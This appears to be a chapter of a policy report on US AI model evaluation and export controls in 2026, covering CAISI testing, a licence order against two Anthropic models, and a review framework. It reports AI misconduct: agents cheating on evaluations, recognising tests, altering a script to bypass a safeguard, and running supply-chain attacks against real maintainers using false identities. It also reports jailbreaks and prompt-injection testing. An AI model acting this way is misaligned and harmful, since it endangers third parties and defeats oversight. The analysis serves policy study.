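While BIS left its control on model weights unenforced, another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was testing AI models with their developers' consent. CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. It cannot require a developer to submit a model, fix a weakness or delay a release. Still, its tests are the closest the US government has to the evidence a committee would need to license AI models.

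### What the developers agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. Each company's memorandum of understanding gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

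The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and later renegotiated both agreements to reflect its priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified environments.

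According to a presentation by NIST (2026), developers also waive their terms of service so that testers can attack a model's protections, and CAISI shares the results confidentially with the developers. If a tester finds a way around a model's filters before launch, the developer can fix it before criminals learn of it. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, writes that CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched.

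In May 2026 the administration had not disclosed the details of these agreements or what controls it might impose because of a test result, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Outsiders could not tell when testers received a model or whether a developer could release it before testing was finished. The 2026 federal review framework addresses timing with a 30-day access period.

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, feared that early review would slow innovation to "the speed of Washington". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wanted reviews to take days or weeks. Janet Vestal Kelly, of the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future, welcomed the reviews as protection for children and jobs. Carvao accepted the case for early tests of dangerous cyber abilities but thought the tests needed statutory limits, clear standards,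 deadlines and a right of appeal. Exporters of physical goods such as milling machines have deadlines and a right of appeal, at least formally.

### Several agencies, without a vote

Testers need specialist knowledge, some of it classified, to judge whether a model's advice on nuclear material is dangerous. CAISI gets help from the TRAINS task force (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it chairs. The founding members in November 2024 were the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department (with ten of its laboratories), the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST.

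The members develop tests together, lend each other experts and equipment, and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. If a new model seems unusually good at biology, scientists from the National Institutes of Health might write the test questions, while a Department of Energy laboratory runs the most sensitive ones on a classified computer. CAISI could then share the results that the developer is allowed to see.

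TRAINS brings together a mix of agencies, as the export licensing committees do, but it lacks their powers. It passes findings to national security officials, who use them in their own work. NIST's descriptions include no voting rule or appeal, and a member that considers a model too dangerous has no decision to challenge. The March 2026 list of members did not include the State Department or BIS, so the officials who would handle a licence for a model were not formally among those who tested it.

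### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

CAISI keeps its results on unreleased American models confidential, so its best-documented test is of a Chinese model. Z.ai, a Beijing company, published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, so CAISI could test them without permission. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. They reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that they had set the model up correctly.

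The tasks covered hacking, programming, science and mathematics. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can and is scored on how many of 16 milestones it reaches, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code. CTF-Archive consists of 285 difficult hacking puzzles. In PortBench, a model rewrites a program in another programming language. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private so that developers cannot train on the answers.

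CAISI also limited how much work a model could do. It allowed 300 messages per task on ExploitBench, and a million "weighted tokens" on PortBench and the hacking puzzles. Each token the model writes counts in full, each new token it reads counts as 0.23, and every input token, whether new or repeated, adds another 0.02. A model that writes 500,000 tokens and takes in ten million, of which one million are new, has used 930,000 weighted tokens.

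For these tests, CAISI used versions of the American models that lacked outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, but kept the refusals that developers had trained into them. To test the safeguards themselves, CAISI used the versions that ordinary customers use.

The models achieved these scores, in percent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Anthropic's Opus 4.8 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Anthropic's Mythos Preview |
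|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 scored well below the other models on hacking and programming but close to them on science questions, where every model scored above 90 percent. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on one of the two hacking tests and lower on the other. An agency that wanted to restrict only the model best at hacking would have to decide which test mattered more.

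CAISI combines such scores using a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50 percent when the two are equal. CAISI finds the values that best fit the results and converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 more points mean ten times the odds of success. In May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, had 800 points and GPT-5.5 had 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

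CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking. In its safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers added publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat refusals). But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involved building attacks but contained no openly malicious wording.

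### How far Chinese open-weight models trail

These comparisons matter for export controls because if the United States denies a foreign user a model, that user may soon be able to download a similar one. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best publicly released American models. The tests DeepSeek chose to report suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it committed to its tests before seeing any results, whereas DeepSeek could choose tests that suited it. However, CAISI is not neutral either, since part of its job is to promote the use of American AI abroad.

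The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's counterpart, found a smaller gap in hacking. In July 2026 it reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the gap was larger on long simulated attacks than on short tasks. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought that open models often lacked some of the general ability of closed ones.

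Later that month the two institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average Kimi K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 step 11, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

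If the gap stays between four and eight months, a buyer who cannot get an American model in January could download a comparable one between May and September. That may be long enough for software companies to fix the flaws the American model could find, but a licence requirement lasting years would need another justification. These estimates compare publicly available models. Developers also have stronger unreleased models, and the gap to those is presumably larger.

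### What a test can miss

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because red teaming can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. Testers may miss an ability because they write poor instructions or are unlucky. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 35 percent chance of failing all of ten attempts.

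The amount of computation and the tools allowed in a test can change the result considerably. AISI found that agents (models that work through many steps with software tools) solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computation. In CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI also reported GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench as 21.4 percent in one publication and 24 percent in another that month. Even this small difference would matter if a licence requirement began at 22 percent.

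Testers can also overlook weaknesses in safeguards. None of 31 publicly known attacks made GLM-5.2 follow instructions that the testers had hidden in emails and documents. CAISI then used an automated system that creates and refines attacks for each model, and GLM-5.2 failed after fewer attempts than the American models. In February 2026, AISI announced a new automated technique that found jailbreaks for even the best-defended systems. An unchanged model that had withstood every known attack in January might therefore have failed a month later.

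Some errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. The Last Ones has no staff defending the network and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that completes it might fail against a well-run company. AISI found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A model that cheats can score high without the skill the test is meant to measure, and a tester who checks only the final result might not notice. AI researcher Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press, in a story América TeVé published in Spanish, that an agent could book the right flight and still make an enormous mistake along the way.

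A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, which is a harder problem. In an April 2026 experiment, AISI placed an agent in a closed test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave with customers, and more tests of the same kind will not help much. Testers can make simulations more realistic or compare results with records of actual use, but those records are available only after release.

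### Two verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of its coding agent, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In one case, Astra altered a script to get around a safeguard on a live system.

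On 28 September 2026, AISI published a less reassuring result from a test of whether models would attack simulated maintainers of open-source software without being told to. In such supply-chain attacks, an intruder tampers with software that others later install. Astra completed one in 29.2 percent of runs and Sol in 6.3 percent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off.

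Both results can be correct, but an agency that had received only one of them would have had a misleading picture. OpenAI simulated ordinary work inside a company, where serious misbehaviour was rare for either model, while AISI created a situation with an incentive to attack. AISI's figure therefore does not mean that three in ten customers would see such an attack. An attack in an unfamiliar setting remains possible despite OpenAI's result, and the company acknowledged that its tests were less informative if the model could recognise them.

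### Could a licence depend on these tests?

Test results give only a lower bound on what a model can do, so they support restricting a model better than they support declaring it safe. If a model repeatedly completes a network attack, officials have good grounds for requiring a licence or stronger safeguards. A rule that exempted every model without a dangerous test result would favour developers whose testing was poor, a weakness that the ENFORCE Act also had.

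An agency could reduce this problem by specifying the tools, budget, number of attempts and model version before testing began. It would also have to decide which score was too high, and CAISI's published reports set no such limit. Those reports compare models with each other, which helps officials judge whether a restriction would achieve anything.

The results also become outdated quickly. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 became only the second model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By July the best models succeeded in six or seven of ten. A licensing decision based on a comparison from April could have been out of date by August.

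Using test results in licensing decisions could also make the results harder to get. Developers currently give CAISI unprotected versions of their models and let it attack them, partly because they learn about weaknesses privately. If Commerce could use the same results to stop a release, a developer would have a reason to offer a weaker version or less time for testing. An agency with licensing powers would probably need a legal right to demand access, which the memoranda do not provide.

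### Agents that reached real people

Red teaming can itself cause harm if testers do not contain the model. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system during a cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models, and that in ten of these runs an agent had taken action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

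In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, and found no evidence of harm. It notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and others who were affected.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unauthorised actions. This rate is a poor guide to how often such actions would happen elsewhere, because most of them belonged to one connected series and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, mistakes in the set-up led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. Other agents broke the rules even though they had what they needed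 to solve the task legitimately. AISI could not establish whether the agents always knew they were dealing with real people.

This was one of several such cases. Earlier in July, nearly 700 OpenAI agents had taken part in breaking into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests since April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI's outside testing partner, Irregular, then found another case, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

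AISI has since tightened its rules. Testers must justify internet access for each evaluation, and the institute is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run. It also checks more carefully that agents can solve a task in the intended way. Limiting internet access makes tests somewhat less realistic, because a real attacker would have it. But testers can copy websites and software into a closed network and allow connections only to the services a task requires.

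CAISI also tests models with their outer safeguards disabled, so a US rule on red teaming would need similar conditions. It would have to require testers to isolate agents from each other as well as from the internet, since agents in the British test had left each other messages and accounts. The rule should also name someone who can stop a run immediately and who must warn anyone the model has reached. Without such conditions, a law requiring more red teaming would also create more chances for an accident.

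### Ten million dollars and an acting director

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación. Other agencies contribute staff and equipment through TRAINS, so the government can do more than the budget suggests. The budget is still small for a centre that has to keep up with five American developers as well as new Chinese models. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

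CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. It hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. Chris Fall was the "newly appointed" director when CAISI announced its May agreements, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In November the head of NIST was acting director of the centre, which by then was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

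The centre's publications had become less frequent too. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described a reported order to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. CAISI nevertheless published its findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. The order may not have covered Chinese models such as these, because the administration's AI Action Plan tells CAISI to publish evaluations of them. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports on how safely some systems performed had stopped. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

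Publishing a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers, and developers might share less with CAISI if they expected the information to become public. CAISI could still publish how it ran a test and how the model compared with others without describing the attacks, as it did with GLM-5.2. If it publishes nothing about American models, outsiders cannot tell whether it found a problem or whether anyone acted on it.

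### Closer to the White House

In November 2026, two former officials speaking anonymously told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The White House did not answer specific questions about the request. The story does not identify any altered test results.

Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings to please technology companies. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argued that the government was treating model safety as a national security matter to justify secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. It adds to the concern that the request was informal, because a formal order would at least show who could ask for changes to a report and who was responsible for the final version.

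Others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. Its staff could find a serious weakness and still have no power to make a developer fix it, whereas a White House official might reach the company's chief executive the same day. The centre already answered to the Secretary of Commerce, so it was never fully independent.

The White House might act on more of the centre's findings while letting the public see fewer of them. This arrangement would be easier to trust if the centre recorded its conclusions before briefing political officials and later published a version without sensitive details. The centre's role is also uncertain because the administration encourages companies to test their own models or hire outside evaluators, and some bills in Congress would give federal testing to the National Security Agency.

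## The June 2026 order that put two Anthropic models under licence

CAISI can find a weakness in a model but cannot restrict who uses it. BIS can do so through export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026. On 9 June the company had released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June Commerce required a licence before any foreign person could use either version.

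Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the June 2026 order was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days.

### Eighteen days in June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's is-informed letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required a licence to export, re-export or transfer the two models anywhere outside the United States, or to any foreign person inside it. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic would have to apply for individual licences and faced penalties for not complying.

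A "foreign person" is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or any company incorporated abroad. That included some of Anthropic's employees. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Its older models stayed online.

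Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes. The letter removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and agencies listed in an annex, and for their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access. It did not mention Fable 5.

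Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with an additional filter. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations.

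### Amazon's report and the quarrel with the Pentagon

The government says it issued the order because Fable's safeguards had failed. An administration official told Axios that Commerce acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

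The other company was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that less capable models found the same flaws and that all eight models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the weakness gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models. But this comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and a more persistent user might have obtained more.

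It is unclear who in the government checked Amazon's claim before the letter went out. In July a member of Congress asked Kessler, the head of BIS, about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler replied that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026) and said it reflected an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, CAISI either had not judged the old safeguards inadequate before 12 June or changed its mind within weeks.

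Critics suspected that the order had more to do with an earlier dispute over how the government could use Anthropic's models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) recounts that in February the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop contract terms barring mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's measures, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later called the record justifying them "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). When Commerce issued its own order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it.

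Allies of the administration denied any connection, and the evidence for one is circumstantial. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. This suggests that officials were worried about cyber abilities in general. Anthropic received an order rather than a request, but the administration says it had made a request before issuing the order.

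### No sign that agencies had identified the technology

Commerce did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg printed it on 16 June. Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the part of ECRA's section 1758 that lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technology.

That provision covers technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", according to the text on FindLaw. Subsection (a) sets out the interagency process, which must include a period for public comment. On a plain reading, an interim control can restrict a technology quickly, but only after the agencies have identified it through that process.

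There is no public sign that the agencies had identified models like these. BIS had asked for comments on AI as a broad category in 2018, and the weights entry of January 2025 used a computation threshold that BIS was not enforcing. Kessler told Congress that the letter had gone through no interagency review and needed none, because State, Defense and Energy do not have to approve is-informed letters. His answer is fair for letters in general, but it does not explain how Commerce met the condition in subsection (a).

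The government could reply that the agencies are allowed to use classified information and had identified the technology in secret, or that emergency powers would be worthless if officials had to invite comments first. The second reply is somewhat persuasive, since Congress must have meant interim controls to be fast. It would be more persuasive if Commerce had then begun the public process, but the National Law Review reported that by July nothing about the order had appeared in the Federal Register.

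Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, also point out that ECRA defines technology as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use another item. A design for a missile engine is necessary to build the engine, but Lutnick did not say which item Fable 5 was necessary for. Previous controls had covered a model's weights, which are easier to treat as a technology than the running model is.

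### When a Canadian lawyer uses Fable 5

Suppose a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a contract. The model runs on a server in the United States, and she receives a few paragraphs of text. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on what counts as the export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities:

| What counts as the export | Whom a control would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
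| The model's weights | Foreign employees who can reach the weights | Customers never receive them |
| Certain answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who receive those answers | The letter named whole models |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS had treated cloud computing as a service |

Commerce's position was strongest for the weights and weakest for the lawyer in Toronto. In January 2009 BIS had advised that selling computing capacity through the cloud is a service outside the EAR. In 2011 it applied this reasoning to foreign staff who maintain a cloud provider's servers, advising that this work does not in itself involve a deemed export of customers' files to them (DeButts 2014). The staff might still need a licence for other controlled technology that they see. In November 2014 BIS extended the same reasoning to software that customers use in the cloud without downloading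 it. All three opinions were still on BIS's website in 2026.

In the government's favour, export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, as the export lawyer Loveless points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Commerce could add that users can extract some of a model's abilities without its weights. In a practice called distillation, a rival developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

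The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The rules on deemed exports also exempt object code, although a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The risk of distillation is a good reason to limit bulk use and to block particular laboratories, but it is little reason to restrict a lawyer working on one contract.

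Congress also seems to have doubted that BIS had the power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign users' remote access to controlled US technology. Legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt, so the vote does not prove that BIS lacked the power.

### A military-intelligence rule for every foreigner

Lutnick's other ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (2025) lets the agency tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports". The agency can do this only if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will serve, or end up with, the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia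 and Venezuela.

The government's best argument is that this paragraph limits the reason for a licence requirement but not the destination. A Russian military intelligence officer could open an account from Brazil, or pose as the lawyer in Toronto. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services.

But read that broadly, the rule would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any useful online product. The word "specific" would mean nothing if it covered every foreign person. The regulation also defines a military-intelligence end use narrowly, as work such as developing, operating or repairing munitions and certain other military items in support of an intelligence unit. Lutnick did not say which such use the models would serve. His second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, which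 suggests that Commerce saw little risk of diversion through them.

Commerce may have had a narrower option. *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*, the 2021 Bureau of Industry and Security rule that created these controls, also restricted what US persons do for such intelligence services, even when no item under the EAR is involved. Commerce could perhaps have used that restriction to forbid Anthropic from serving them, without deciding whether access is an export. This would not have affected the Canadian lawyer, though it also would not have stopped an officer who hid his identity.

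### A customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order. Anthropic itself did not go to court. Legion argues that Commerce exceeded its authority under ECRA and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argues that Fable and its answers are informational materials, which the law on economic emergency powers protects.

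Legion probably has to prove a clear departure from the statute, which the textile company Changji Esquel failed to do. Lawyers disagree about whether access is an export, so that argument may not be clear enough. The argument about the missing identification looks more promising, because the condition is in the statute's text. A court might also decide that the case ended when Commerce lifted the controls.

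As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a court ruling on the letter or of a later letter restricting the two models. Commerce could therefore send a similar letter to another developer without a court having decided whether the first was lawful.

### What the letter achieved and what it cost

Commerce had a serious risk to consider. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model behind safeguards, so a jailbreak that defeated all of them would have given the public something close to Mythos 5. If officials believed this had happened, they could not wait months for a new rule. The letter took effect within hours, and within three weeks Anthropic had strengthened its filter and promised closer cooperation.

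The order was unusually broad, and speed does not explain why. Commerce normally uses such letters for sales to particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes letters about chip equipment for named parties in China. In April 2025 BIS sent Nvidia a broader letter covering all exports of its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. That letter still applied to only one recognisable product and one country.

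The June order also took a tool away from network defenders. More than a hundred cyber and technology executives asked the administration to lift the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that allies' cyber capabilities suffered too. At the G7 summit, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that a country able to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt its own AI companies and the economies that depend on them. Rozenshtein notes that barring foreign employees could have kept out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

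Anthropic also had no published standard to meet. The first letter did not describe the security concern in detail, and the terms for lifting the controls came from private talks. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Commerce for its legal authority, technical evaluations, review process and criteria (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

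A standard would have to specify what kind of danger justifies restricting a model. An article in Tech Policy Press contrasts two tests: whether the model adds to what adversaries can already do with other tools, and whether it has a sensitive ability at all, however common. Anthropic's defence relies on the first test. Under the second, Commerce could have restricted Fable 5, but also the eight models that reproduced the demonstration.

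### Rasser's steps between inaction and shutdown

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the government had no trusted way to check Amazon's claim and no proportionate remedy. He wants Congress to create an agency for AI security reviews, with its own emergency powers, adequate resources and protection against political and industry influence. Allied governments could eventually recognise each other's reviews. The same process would apply to every developer whose model raised comparable concerns. He does not ask the agency to take Anthropic's claims on trust.

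The measures that Anthropic and Commerce used in June suggest what proportionate steps could be. If such an agency had received Amazon's report on 11 June, it could have reproduced the finding that day and run the same requests on other models. If the weakness was minor, the agency could have left Fable 5 online and set a deadline for a better filter. If it was broader, the agency could have made Anthropic send all cybersecurity requests to an older model until the company had fixed it. The next step would have been to limit the model to vetted organisations. The last step, a full suspension, would have been for a jailbreak that attackers were already using to cause serious harm.

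Rasser expects the objection that companies or politicians would capture the agency. He answers that one company's unvalidated claim about another's product had just led to a worldwide shutdown, which he regards as the definition of capture. An agency that had to reproduce a claim before acting would be harder to use this way. It would still depend on companies for reports and models, and would need testers available at short notice, which CAISI would struggle to provide on its present budget.

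The Atlantic Council's article proposes limits on the last step. Officials would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence. Under these rules, Congress would have had the finding on the June order by 14 June. Without renewal, the order would have expired by 12 July, so the expiry date alone would not have brought Fable 5 back any sooner.

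### Safeguards as the price of release

Under the settlement, Commerce approved a list of users for Mythos 5, which has fewer protections, much as it approves validated end-users of chips. Fable 5 became available to the general public again once Anthropic had improved its safeguards. In effect, the government had to know who the customers were only when a model's safeguards were weaker.

Anthropic's main change was to a classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The new version stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases, and Anthropic says the remaining cases yield too little detail to help an attacker. A technique that fails 99 times in 100 still has about a 63 percent chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. A licence condition therefore has to require the developer to notice the first 50 attempts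 and close the account, as well as to run the classifier. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly to detect such repeated attempts.

Stronger filters also disrupt legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately blocks many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and the new classifier interrupts ordinary programming more often. A regulator would have to measure wrongly blocked requests as well as successful jailbreaks, because a developer judged only on jailbreaks could satisfy the regulator by making the model nearly useless to people who repair software.

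Nor could a licence require safeguards that nobody can bypass. Anthropic says that this is probably impossible for any developer, and that applying such a standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it makes possible
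- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first point, because weaker models could do the same. A score would give officials a better reason to act than the existence of a jailbreak alone. But the companies drafting the scale would also be subject to it, and developers have an interest in low scores, so an official tester would have to do the scoring. Officials would also have to decide in advance what score justifies which response.

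Anthropic's promises in return resemble a CFIUS mitigation agreement. They include early government access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. A company that breaks a CFIUS agreement can be fined, as T-Mobile was for $60 million, but the public account of Anthropic's commitments names no penalty and no agency to check them. Kessler did warn in Congress that BIS could restrict the models of developers who stay outside the voluntary review process President Trump ordered in June, according to S&P Global.

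If Commerce sends another letter of this kind, its effect will depend partly on whether the developer can verify its customers' nationality. During the dispute, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer on Mondaq. With reliable checks, the company could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans, but the lawyer in Toronto would still lose access, and every user might have to prove their nationality.

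## The voluntary review framework and the White House task force, June to December 2026

The voluntary review process that Kessler mentioned to Congress comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic. Under the order, developers can let the government examine a model with strong hacking abilities before releasing it outside the company. The administration finished the detailed framework by August but decided not to publish it. In September, six companies signed a separate accord on safety controls, and in October, a task force led by the Director of National Intelligence began to study what else the government should do.

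None of these arrangements lets an official stop a release. The Commerce Department says it can do so under export control law, so critics doubt that developers can treat the review as voluntary.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign a version of the order in May but postponed it. Axios reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks spoke to him the night before or that morning. Trump said he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way" of the US lead over China. The version he signed cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

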